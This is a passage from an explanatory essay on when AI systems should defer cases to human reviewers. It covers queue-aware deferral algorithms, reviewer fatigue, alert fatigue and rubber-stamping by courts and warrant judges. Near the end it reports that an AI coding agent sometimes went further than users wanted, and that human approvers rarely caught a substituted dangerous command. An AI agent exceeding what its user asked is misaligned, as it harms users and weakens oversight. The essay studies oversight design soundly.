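With these costs, the lowest threshold the best policy uses is 5%. In earlier rounds the threshold is higher even when the queue is empty, because deferring a case now can make it more costly to defer a later one. Suppose the AI is in the second-to-last round and the final application will have a 10% chance of error. Half the time, the expert finishes the deferred case at once and it costs nothing. Otherwise the case is still there in the last round, where it costs 1 for that round and another 1, on average, in the final clearing. It also raises the last-round threshold from 5% to 15%, so the AI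 keeps the final application at an expected error cost of 2 instead of deferring it at a cost of 1, which adds 1 more. Deferring the earlier case therefore costs 3 half the time, which gives a marginal cost of 1.5 and a threshold of 7.5%.

### Learning only from deferred cases

These calculations need the AI's chance of error, but at first the AI has only a confidence signal. In the main example in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model answers the same question many times, and the signal is the share of answers that agree. The system has to learn how often the model is right at each level of agreement.

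The AI can learn this only from the experts. If it keeps a case, nobody tells it whether it was right, and if it defers, it finds out when an expert gets to the case. This selective feedback is a harsher condition than either of the two settings Reid and colleagues consider. In one, the system sees how well the model would have done even when a person decides. In the other, it sees the result of whichever decision it used, including the model's own. An investment firm can get this kind of feedback by checking its model's picks against the market, but a permit office often can't.

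When an AI gets feedback only on the cases it defers, an early overestimate of its accuracy is hard to correct. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence, and experts review its first five cases at that level. The chance that all five are correct is about one in six. If they are, an AI that takes the average at face value will estimate its accuracy at 100% and stop deferring such cases. It then gets no more reviews that could reveal its 30% error rate. But an underestimate corrects itself, because the AI keeps deferring cases and the reviews raise its estimate.

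The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore acts on a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy. The estimate starts at zero for every confidence level and then becomes the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far, with a margin that depends on how many cases the system will handle in total. For a run of 100,000 cases, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of only 6%, 50 out of 50 give 76%, and 200 out of 200 give 93%. With a council that took 36 items a year, the estimate would rise very slowly. After a year it would be only 68%, even if all 36 items were at the same confidence level and the AI had been right every time.

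The algorithm uses this low estimate in the queue calculation, so it still defers less when the backlog is long. But it can also keep cases that it should defer. If the AI underestimates its accuracy on future cases, it overestimates how much they will need the experts and therefore overvalues a place in the queue.

The researchers measure regret, the extra loss from having to learn the AI's accuracy, compared with a policy that knows it from the start. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. A hundred times as many cases would lead to roughly ten times as much regret, or a tenth as much per case. If the AI's accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in general, except possibly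 by logarithmic factors in the worst case.

### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

They tested the algorithm with two small Qwen language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round a question waited. A new question arrived every round, and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing one. The queue held up to eight questions. With these penalties, deferring a question was never worthwhile if the model had more than about a 69% chance of getting it right.

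On the mathematics problems, the share of agreeing answers was a fair guide to accuracy. A simple rule that treated this share as the probability of being right, and never learned, did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. Agreement was a much weaker guide on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, even when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, the simple rule had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. Regret counts only losses beyond those of the best policy, so total losses differed by a much smaller factor.

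KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and question set, in some cases only a quarter of the original's. A version with no pessimism fell into the trap of early optimism. So some pessimism was necessary in these tests, but less than the theory prescribes.

The researchers also compared their method with algorithms that learn but ignore the queue. When the expert could finish every question before the next one arrived, taking the queue into account brought no benefit, so an office whose officers finish their cases each day can do without it. When the expert was slower, the methods that took the queue into account generally performed much better.

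In all these tests, the questions came at random from a fixed set and the expert kept the same average speed. The theory assumes the same, so it allows for random variation from day to day, but not for a summer when half the officers are away or a new zoning code that doubles the number of difficult applications.

### Letting the queue set the price

Lykouris and Weng allow both arrivals and staffing to change over time in ways the AI can't predict. Their setting is content moderation. The AI immediately keeps or removes each post, and it may also queue the post for human review. Its decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. Each post has a lifetime, after which nobody looks at it, so a review would do no good.

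Their rule, BACID (short for balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay), weighs the loss that a review could prevent against the congestion it would add. The AI admits a post to the queue if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from leaving the AI's decision unreviewed, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β converts losses into queue places, and a larger β means more reviews and a longer queue.

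One of their simulations has text posts that are equally likely to be harmful or harmless and that last for 10,000 periods. The AI can do no better than guess, so r is 0.5. The simulation also has videos that last for 1,000 periods and are harmful 95% of the time. The AI's best choice is to remove every video, which is a mistake for about one in 20, so r is 0.05. With the recommended β, about 0.007, the left side of the rule is about 35 for a text post and 0.35 for a video. The AI therefore admits a text post if no more than 35 text posts are waiting, but admits a video only if no other video is waiting.

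Dividing both sides by β shows that Q/β acts as the shadow price, which nobody has to forecast. If reviewers go home, the queue grows, the price rises and the AI stops admitting posts. The price falls again when they come back. When a reviewer is free, the system picks the type of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type, and gives the reviewer the post in that queue that has waited longest.

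Judging such a rule requires an achievable benchmark. If all the reviewers in a simulation come on duty after the posts have expired, a benchmark that totals posts and reviewers over the whole period will still count every post as reviewable. Lykouris and Weng therefore divide time into windows and let the benchmark admit no more posts in each window than the reviewers then on duty could handle.

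Against this benchmark, the average regret of a fixed threshold can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. BACID's average regret grows at most with the square root of the product of that lifetime and the number of post types. If posts stay relevant 100 times longer, the regret of a fixed threshold can become 100 times larger, while the bound for BACID becomes ten times larger. The paper also proves that no deterministic policy whose rules stay the same over time can avoid square-root growth in every setting. These bounds come from the 2024 version of the paper. The 2025 revision is titled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*.

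They then simulated a system that repeatedly alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for the next 1,000. On average, the reviewers could finish 0.38 posts per period. A fixed rule that admitted every borderline post would have sent them 0.40, so the queue would have kept growing. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while the regret of five rules that did not use the queue length was much higher. One of the five was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period and adjusted its admissions accordingly, so even perfect information about staffing did not make up for not checking how many posts were waiting. However, the simulation had only two types of post, and BACID was given information in advance about how harmful each type tended to be.

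### A place in the queue reserved for learning

When the AI has to learn how harmful each type is, the natural first step is to assume that a review will prevent the largest loss consistent with the evidence so far. Like KL-PBD's pessimism about the AI, this optimism about reviews sends doubtful cases to people. Lykouris and Weng show that this optimism can still fail when several types compete for the same reviewers.

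In their example, only text posts arrive at first, and they fill the queue. When videos start arriving, the AI has no data on them and assumes the greatest possible benefit from reviewing them. But videos have short lifetimes, so even on that assumption it lets no more than eight wait at a time. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers always take from the longest queue, so in the simulation they never reviewed a video. Still without data, the AI kept estimating that videos were harmless on average and left all of them up, although 95% were harmful.

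Each of these choices was sensible for the post at hand, since reviewing a text post prevented more loss. But the rule didn't account for how reviewing one video would also improve the AI's decisions on every later video.

Their remedy is a second queue, which holds at most one post. When a post arrives and this queue is empty, the AI checks whether it can tell if posts of that type are harmful on average. If either answer could still be right by more than a small margin, the post goes into the second queue, and reviewers see it before anything else. Once the evidence is clear, or a wrong answer would make little difference, posts of that type no longer enter this queue. The number of these reviews grows only logarithmically with time. In the simulation, the AI learned early that videos were harmful.

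With this addition, the regret bound is the same as when the AI knows everything from the start, plus terms that shrink the longer the system runs. Another version groups types that take a similar time to review and learns from features they share, so its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of types grows.

A permit office could similarly reserve one review place for types of application that never rank high enough for review and about which the AI is still in doubt. An officer would then occasionally see a home-business application, and the AI could find out if its usual answer was wrong. Five random reviews a month serve a similar purpose, but they fall mostly on common types that the office already knows well.

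### Reviewers who are always right

The experts in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* always give the correct answer, and the reviewers in Lykouris and Weng's model always see exactly how harmful a post is. Both models therefore go back to using only how likely the AI is to be wrong, not how likely the person is. With an empty queue in the last round, the rule in the table above would use up a place in the queue to send the officer the railway extension described earlier, although the AI is more likely to get it right.

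If the office knows how accurate its officers are, this part is easy to fix. The AI compares M(b) with c_e times the deferral gain instead of c_e times its own chance of error. The percentages in the table then refer to the officer's advantage over the AI, so with three cases waiting in the last round, the AI would defer only if the officer's chance of being right were more than 35 percentage points higher than its own.

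The effect on learning is harder to repair, because both systems treat the reviewer's answer as the truth. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions and the officer on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of cases, so the AI will underestimate its accuracy by four percentage points and defer more often than it should. Lykouris and Weng name imperfect reviewers as an open question. Any correction based on an officer's past record also assumes that the officer is as accurate with 40 cases waiting as with four.

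## How reviewers' accuracy changes as their workload rises

The methods described so far treat a reviewer's chance of being right on a case as the same whether it is the third of the day or the ninetieth. If accuracy falls as the workload rises, every extra deferral also makes the reviewer less accurate on the other cases.

### How deferring too much causes errors

Suppose the AI is right on 70% of the cases it might defer in a month. The officers' average accuracy is 95% minus 0.3 percentage points for every case they receive. Both figures are invented. If the AI defers n cases, the expected number of errors that review prevents is

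n × (0.95 − 0.003n − 0.70) = 0.25n − 0.003n²

| Cases deferred | Officers' average accuracy | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89.0% | 3.8 |
| 42 | 82.4% | 5.2 |
| 60 | 77.0% | 4.2 |
| 80 | 71.0% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 65.0% | −5.0 |

The benefit of review peaks at 42 cases. An office doesn't need to hit that number exactly, since any load from 34 to 50 cases prevents at least five errors. But once the load reaches 84 cases, twice the peak, review does more harm than good.

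Comparing the officers with the AI one case at a time would not reveal this. With 43 cases, the officers would be right on 82.1% of them and the AI on 70%, so the standard rule would defer the 43rd. Having the officers review that case prevents 0.121 expected errors, but it also lowers their accuracy on the other 42 by 0.3 percentage points, which adds 0.126. An AI that kept deferring as long as the officers were more accurate would stop only at 83 cases, when their review would prevent less than a tenth of an error in total.

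The best number of cases to send to reviewers is lower if the later cases benefit less from review. If the AI is right on 70% of the first 30 cases and 80% of the rest, it should send only the first 30.

How steeply real reviewers' accuracy falls depends on the cause. They may have less time for each case, tire during a long session, start ignoring frequent alerts, or miss problems because they rarely see any.

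### Less time for each case

The largest study of time pressure comes from the US patent office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the time allowed falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4 for an application about artificial intelligence, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for one about compound tools. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure what happens when the same examiner has less time. They followed nearly 9,000 examiners through about 1.16 million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not get better inventions.

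Examiners granted more patents after each promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after controlling for years of experience. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to justify.

A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The offices there apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Inventions that received US patents from examiners with less time were less likely to be granted patents at those offices, which suggests that some of the extra US grants were mistakes. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), a submission to the US patent office, they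 estimated that the office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

Promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance. At GS-14, for example, examiners gain the right to approve applications without a colleague's signature. But grant rates also rose at lower promotions that bring no such right. Within a grade, grant rates fell as examiners gained experience, then rose again at the next promotion. Frakes and Wasserman still caution that promotion is hard to separate from experience, especially in the lower grades, where examiners stay briefly. This makes the size of the time allowance's effect less certain than its direction.

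The errors went mostly one way because US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. In a permit office, the default might be the AI's recommendation, with officers having to give reasons for overturning it. Hurried officers would then tend to accept the recommendation, so their accuracy would fall towards the AI's 70% and their review would do little harm or good.

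Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that the same staff can handle fewer cases if they spend more time on each. The city's capacity of 50 reviews a month is therefore based on an assumption about how long a proper review takes.

### Tiring over a long session

Reviewers can also become less accurate even when each case gets as much time as before. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms. Their rate of correct recall (how often they rightly flagged a case) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row.

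Zhang and colleagues treat this rate as if it were accuracy. If it were, and if it declined steadily, a radiologist working alongside an AI that is right 70% of the time would become less accurate than the AI after about 67 readings. The radiologist's average over all 100 would still be 72%, so a manager who looked only at daily averages would conclude that the radiologist was better than the AI and miss that the AI should have kept the last third of the readings.

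Accuracy also declines much more slowly than in the permit example. If it falls by a steady 0.12 points per reading, the average falls by only about 0.06 points for each extra case, a fifth of the 0.3 invented for that example. Fatigue of this size would not by itself keep the best number of deferrals as low as 42.

Officers who are short of time need fewer cases or more hours, but tired officers may only need a different timetable. Spreading 50 reviews over a month takes no more working time than doing them in two days. If a long session is unavoidable, officers can start with the cases that would benefit most from their attention.

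### Alerts that people stop heeding

Clinics have long used software that interrupts doctors to ask for a decision, for example by warning that two drugs interact or recommending a vaccine when a doctor opens a patient's record. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of such alerts, according to earlier research that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

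The data covered 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The software showed them over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder. This is a relative fall, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept about 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed any particular day was.

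They found no sign of desensitisation. Among the 46 clinicians with enough data, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. In an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Studies of overload also disagree, and a systematic review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

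Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those with sicker patients get more reminders and have more to do at each visit. They adjusted for this with a count of patients' other illnesses, which may not capture the whole difference. They also measured acceptance rather than accuracy, and a doctor makes no mistake by dismissing the fourth reminder about a vaccine that the patient has refused three times.

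Some alerts are probably not worth sending. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted they dismissed alerts without reading them. The researchers then had about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month removed, and prescribing did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts had little effect, but it does not show that doctors paid more attention to the remaining ones.

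More recent reviews mostly find that alerts are a burden. Of the 48 studies of patient-monitor alerts covered in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than ten. Some of that evidence is self-reported, and it doesn't establish whether the higher number of alerts came before the lower vigilance and additional overrides.

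The timing of alerts can matter as much as their number. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

A permit office can most easily act on the effect of repeated escalations. If an applicant submits revised plans three times, the AI could raise the same concern with the officer each time. It would take less of the officer's attention if the AI added the new plans to the original escalation and noted what had changed.

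### Problems too rare to notice

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 in experiments on visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists perform. The effect can occur even when reviewers aren't tired, so giving them fewer cases won't eliminate it if problems are just as rare among the cases that remain.

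A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on how good the AI is. Suppose an officer checks 50 cases a month and catches 90% of errors when they are common but 60% when they are rare. If the AI is wrong on 30% of the cases, the officer sees 15 errors a month. If a better AI is wrong on 2%, the officer sees one. An office that relied on the officer's record with the old AI would expect the officer to miss 10% of errors, but the officer would actually miss 40%.

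Ranking cases by deferral gain counteracts this effect because it concentrates the AI's likely errors in the small set of cases that people review. Cases drawn at random, such as the five a month that the city uses to check its estimates, contain fewer errors, so officers may be more likely to miss them. It is uncertain how far the effect applies to planning files, because reading a drainage report is different from searching a picture for a hidden object.

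### A company where the review load doubled

Outside the laboratory, several of these pressures can occur together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

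By April 2026, active developers were each writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
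| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If a comment indicates careful review, each person's capacity for careful review hardly changed, and the extra work went to quick approvals or to software. But a missing comment is weak evidence about any single case, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say.

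The commented reviews also got slower. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass careful human review, not by reviewing faster.

Even so, the merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

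It is much weaker evidence that review stayed as good as before. A lenient reviewer merges more, so the merge rate could stay steady even if the code got worse and reviewers lowered their standards. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Software had also taken over much of the checking, so even if quality held up, the study can't separate the software's contribution from that of the remaining human reviews. Nobody measured how many faults a reviewer caught at the old and new workloads.

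Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how reviewers treat the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

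### A deferral policy that allows for fatigue

Zhang and colleagues developed FALCON, a deferral system that takes account of how many cases the reviewer has already handled in a session. In their model, the reviewer's accuracy first rises, as the person warms up, and then falls. If ρ is the number of cases handled so far, accuracy is

w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (ρ / ρ_peak)² up to the peak, and

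w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ_mid)]) after it

Here w_start, w_peak and w_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy. Accuracy peaks at ρ_peak cases, ρ_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and k sets its steepness. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, reaches 90% at the tenth case and can fall as low as 60%. It is still above 89% after 40 cases, but drops to 75% after 60 and about 64% after 70. A reviewer with a curve like this can seem unaffected by the workload until shortly before their accuracy falls sharply.

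Only deferred cases add to ρ, so each deferral changes how accurate the reviewer will be on later ones. FALCON therefore bases each decision on both the case and the current value of ρ. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, earning a point for every correct decision, whether FALCON or the reviewer makes it. It can learn to save a fresh reviewer for harder cases and, later in the day, to decide cases itself that it would have deferred earlier.

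Training also keeps the number of deferrals between a lower and an upper limit. Each limit has its own penalty weight, which works much like λ and rises when the system breaches that limit. To leave about 40% of cases with the AI, Zhang and colleagues set the limits so that the human receives between 55% and 65% of cases.

The lower limit can do harm, as a quota can. In the permit example, a minimum of 60 deferrals would reduce the number of errors prevented from 5.2 to 4.2.

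Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. They scored each method, in effect, by its accuracy averaged over every level of coverage, from sending all cases to the human to sending none. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, leading the best rival by 3.00 points on everyday photographs in 100 categories and by 0.89 to 1.47 points on the other three.

FALCON's advantage was larger when the reviewer tired more. With every method trained for the pattern of fatigue it was tested on, FALCON led on the everyday photographs by 0.80 points when the reviewer hardly tired, 3.83 with normal fatigue and 5.00 when accuracy collapsed quickly. Without special training for these patterns, it still led by 2.45 to 4.64 points. Adding a memory of past workload to one of the older methods, without FALCON's way of training, improved its results when it deferred few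 cases but worsened them when it deferred many.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the reviewers were simulated. Each gave the right answer with probability w(ρ) and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, so hard images caused no more errors or fatigue than easy ones. The reviewers recovered fully between sessions and not at all during them. In one further test, FALCON again beat its rivals when accuracy followed the decline measured in the mammogram study, but the individual answers were still simulated. The experiments therefore support accounting for fatigue where reviewers tire in roughly this way, but they don't show how many reviewers do.

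A real office would also have to know how tired its reviewers are. FALCON counts only the cases it has sent, so an officer who had spent the morning at a public hearing would still start the afternoon with ρ at zero.

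## When human approval becomes a formality

A tired or hurried officer may still try to judge every case, but if too many are waiting, the officer may approve the AI's recommendations without reading them. The files will then show a human decision on every application, although in practice the AI made them all. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving cases without a review that could have changed the outcome.

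### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can keep formal authority while someone else has real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, the superior studies the options and becomes informed with probability E, while a subordinate becomes informed with probability e. An informed superior picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because some options are very bad and choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

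(1 − E) · e

Suppose the permit office's AI always has a recommendation, so e is 1, and the officers have time to inform themselves about 80% of the cases they sign. The AI then has real authority over the other 20%. Now suppose four times as many cases arrive and the officers have the same amount of time to read them. They still sign every case under the same rules, but they can inform themselves about only 20%, so the AI has real authority over 80%.

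In the model, a superior with a reliable, like-minded subordinate also has little reason to study the options herself, even when she has time. She gains B from her own preferred option and αB from the subordinate's, where α measures how well their interests match. Each unit she adds to E is worth B(1 − αe), not counting the effort it takes. That is 0.75B if α and e are both 0.5, but less than 0.10B if both are 0.95.

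Aghion and Tirole see some benefit in overload, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often has more reason to look for good options. The permit office can't count on this benefit, since an AI system presumably prepares a case just as thoroughly no matter how often officers overrule it.

### When a case is worth reading

An officer faces a similar choice with each file. Let p be the chance that the AI's recommendation is faulty, d the chance that a careful reading would reveal the fault, L the harm that correcting it would prevent, and c the cost of reading. Reading the case is worthwhile only if

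p · d · L > c

Suppose a faulty permit does $2,000 of harm, a careful reading takes $40 of the officer's time, and the officer finds 80% of faults. If the AI is wrong on 10% of such permits, each reading prevents $160 of harm on average. If a better AI is wrong on only 2%, each reading prevents $32 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The officer should stop reading once the AI's error rate falls below 2.5%.

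The cost of reading includes whatever else the officer could have done with the time, so it rises with the queue. If a backlog doubles that cost to $80, reading is worthwhile only when at least 5% of the recommendations are faulty. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011), a study of US appeal courts, cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1953 warning that when good applications are buried among worthless ones, someone who has to search the haystack will probably conclude that "the needle is not worth the search".

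The officer may have even less incentive to read the file, because the officer does all the reading while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from a bad permit. If the officer takes only a tenth of that harm into account, reading seems worthwhile to the officer only when at least 25% of the recommendations are faulty. When between 2.5% and 25% are faulty, the city would want the officer to read the file, but the officer would rather sign it without reading it.

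Below 2.5%, skipping the file is sensible, but then the AI should not have deferred the case. Signing a file without reading it adds nothing to the decision and leads the applicant to believe that a person considered the case. Tacit approval, under which some parliaments let a measure pass unless a member objects, at least does not imply that anyone has considered the measure.

### Appeal courts after a surge of cases

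Huang studied what happened to appeals in the United States when two courts suddenly had far more work. In February 2002, the Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. The immigration agency sped up its decisions, and many of the people it ruled against appealed directly to the federal appeal courts, mostly to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California. Caseloads in these two courts rose by more than 40%, while the other circuits were much less affected.

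Huang studied civil appeals, such as copyright and civil rights disputes, whose only connection to the surge was that they competed with the immigration cases for the same judges and staff. Any change in the outcomes of the immigration cases themselves could have come from a change in the quality of those cases. Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned at least part of the lower court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates were about four percentage points lower than Huang would have expected without it. In the other circuits, the rate stayed fairly flat.

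By these figures, roughly four in ten of the Second Circuit's usual reversals disappeared, and three in ten of the Ninth's. An earlier crisis in the Second Circuit supports the link with workload. By 1998, five of its 13 judgeships were vacant, and reversals had fallen. They rose again after four of the seats were filled. A change in the judges' politics is unlikely to explain both the fall and the rise, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

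The appeal courts kept their formal authority, but more of the real authority passed to the trial judges. Huang points out that this can happen while the official standards of review stay the same, which makes it hard to notice. The number of civil appeals did not change suddenly, so people deciding whether to appeal apparently did not react to their lower chances of success.

The study can't show how the change came about. Staff may have done more of the work, or judges may have rejected more arguments on procedural grounds. Huang quotes a judge who warned that some rulings stand because overturning them requires a long, researched opinion. The study also doesn't establish that the missing reversals would have been correct. Huang suggests that an overloaded court may be right to defer more, because an appeal judge's main advantage over a trial judge is having more time to think. If so, forcing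 such a court to overturn more rulings could add errors.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

In Utah, police officers apply for search warrants through an online system that records when a judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these records to study more than 33,000 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that the police withdrew. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less.

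An average adult, reading 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read an application of the median length, 979 words. Judges probably read faster and can skip standard wording. But the recorded time also includes any changes to the warrant and the steps needed to issue it, so it overstates their reading time. Application length had almost no correlation with approval time (0.07), although after adjusting for other factors, an extra 600 words was associated with about one extra minute.

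Some applications need little thought. Requests for blood tests in drink-driving cases mostly follow a template, and judges typically approved them in about two minutes. Leaving these out raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

Refusals took a median of 6:54, more than twice as long as approvals, even though one missing element is enough to reject an application and an approval requires checking them all. The researchers conclude that judges open an application expecting to approve it. The system also makes refusing more work, because the judge has to give a reason, whereas the warrant for an approval is already mostly filled in.

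De Figueiredo and colleagues do not call this a pure rubber stamp. Judges regularly refused applications, and some approved fewer than 80% while colleagues in the same district approved nearly all. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. The researchers also read 231 random approved warrants and found that several had very thin grounds. In one case, police who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got a warrant to take DNA from two people without explaining what the DNA would show.

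Overload is only one possible cause of these quick reviews. Judges on warrant duty also handle arrest warrants, bail and protective orders, and the number of warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. But the study did not test whether judges read less when they had more to do. It also cites research from 1985, long before electronic warrants, in which the median length of 84 proceedings was two minutes and 12 seconds. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that online forms remove a deterrent to weak applications, because applying in person took so much effort that police had reason to do it only when they were fairly sure of their grounds. If so, judges now have to catch more weak applications in the same three minutes.

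Members of the Utah judiciary have questioned the study's conclusions (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). Other parts of the United States probably have similar problems, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal.

### Permission prompts for an AI agent

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default for permission before running a command on a user's computer or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97%.

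Users were much more critical when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of the plans. Some of them may have wanted the task done differently without having found an error. Still, a plan gives the user a real choice, while most individual commands are routine and usually right to approve.

Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 hired testers who knew the experiment only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the fatigue measured in other studies, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

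An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Human reviewers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so adding them would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default on several plans. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk, which makes L small in the reading inequality. The automated check also did worse in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

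### What an approval rate can hide

A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are checking requests. Suppose 1,000 requests include 20 harmful ones, and two reviewers each refuse 70. One reads carefully and could catch all 20, while the other refuses at random and would catch between one and two on average.

| Reviewer | Requests refused | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
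| Careful | 70 | 18 | 52 |
| Random | 70 | 1.4 on average | 68.6 on average |

Both reviewers approve 93% of requests, but the careful one stops nearly 13 times as many harmful requests as the other. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 20 harmful requests and approve the remaining 98%, and so would look more lax than either if judged by approval rate.

An approval rate shows that a reviewer missed harmful requests only if it is too high for the known number of them. If a reviewer refuses five requests from a batch known to contain 20 harmful ones, at least 15 harmful ones must have got through. Usually, though, nobody knows how many requests were harmful. De Figueiredo and colleagues stress that they cannot reliably measure how many warrant applications should have failed. Police officers learn what judges accept, so most applications may well deserve approval. Huang similarly points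 out that a court that overturns more rulings may still be the more lenient one if it receives more bad rulings.

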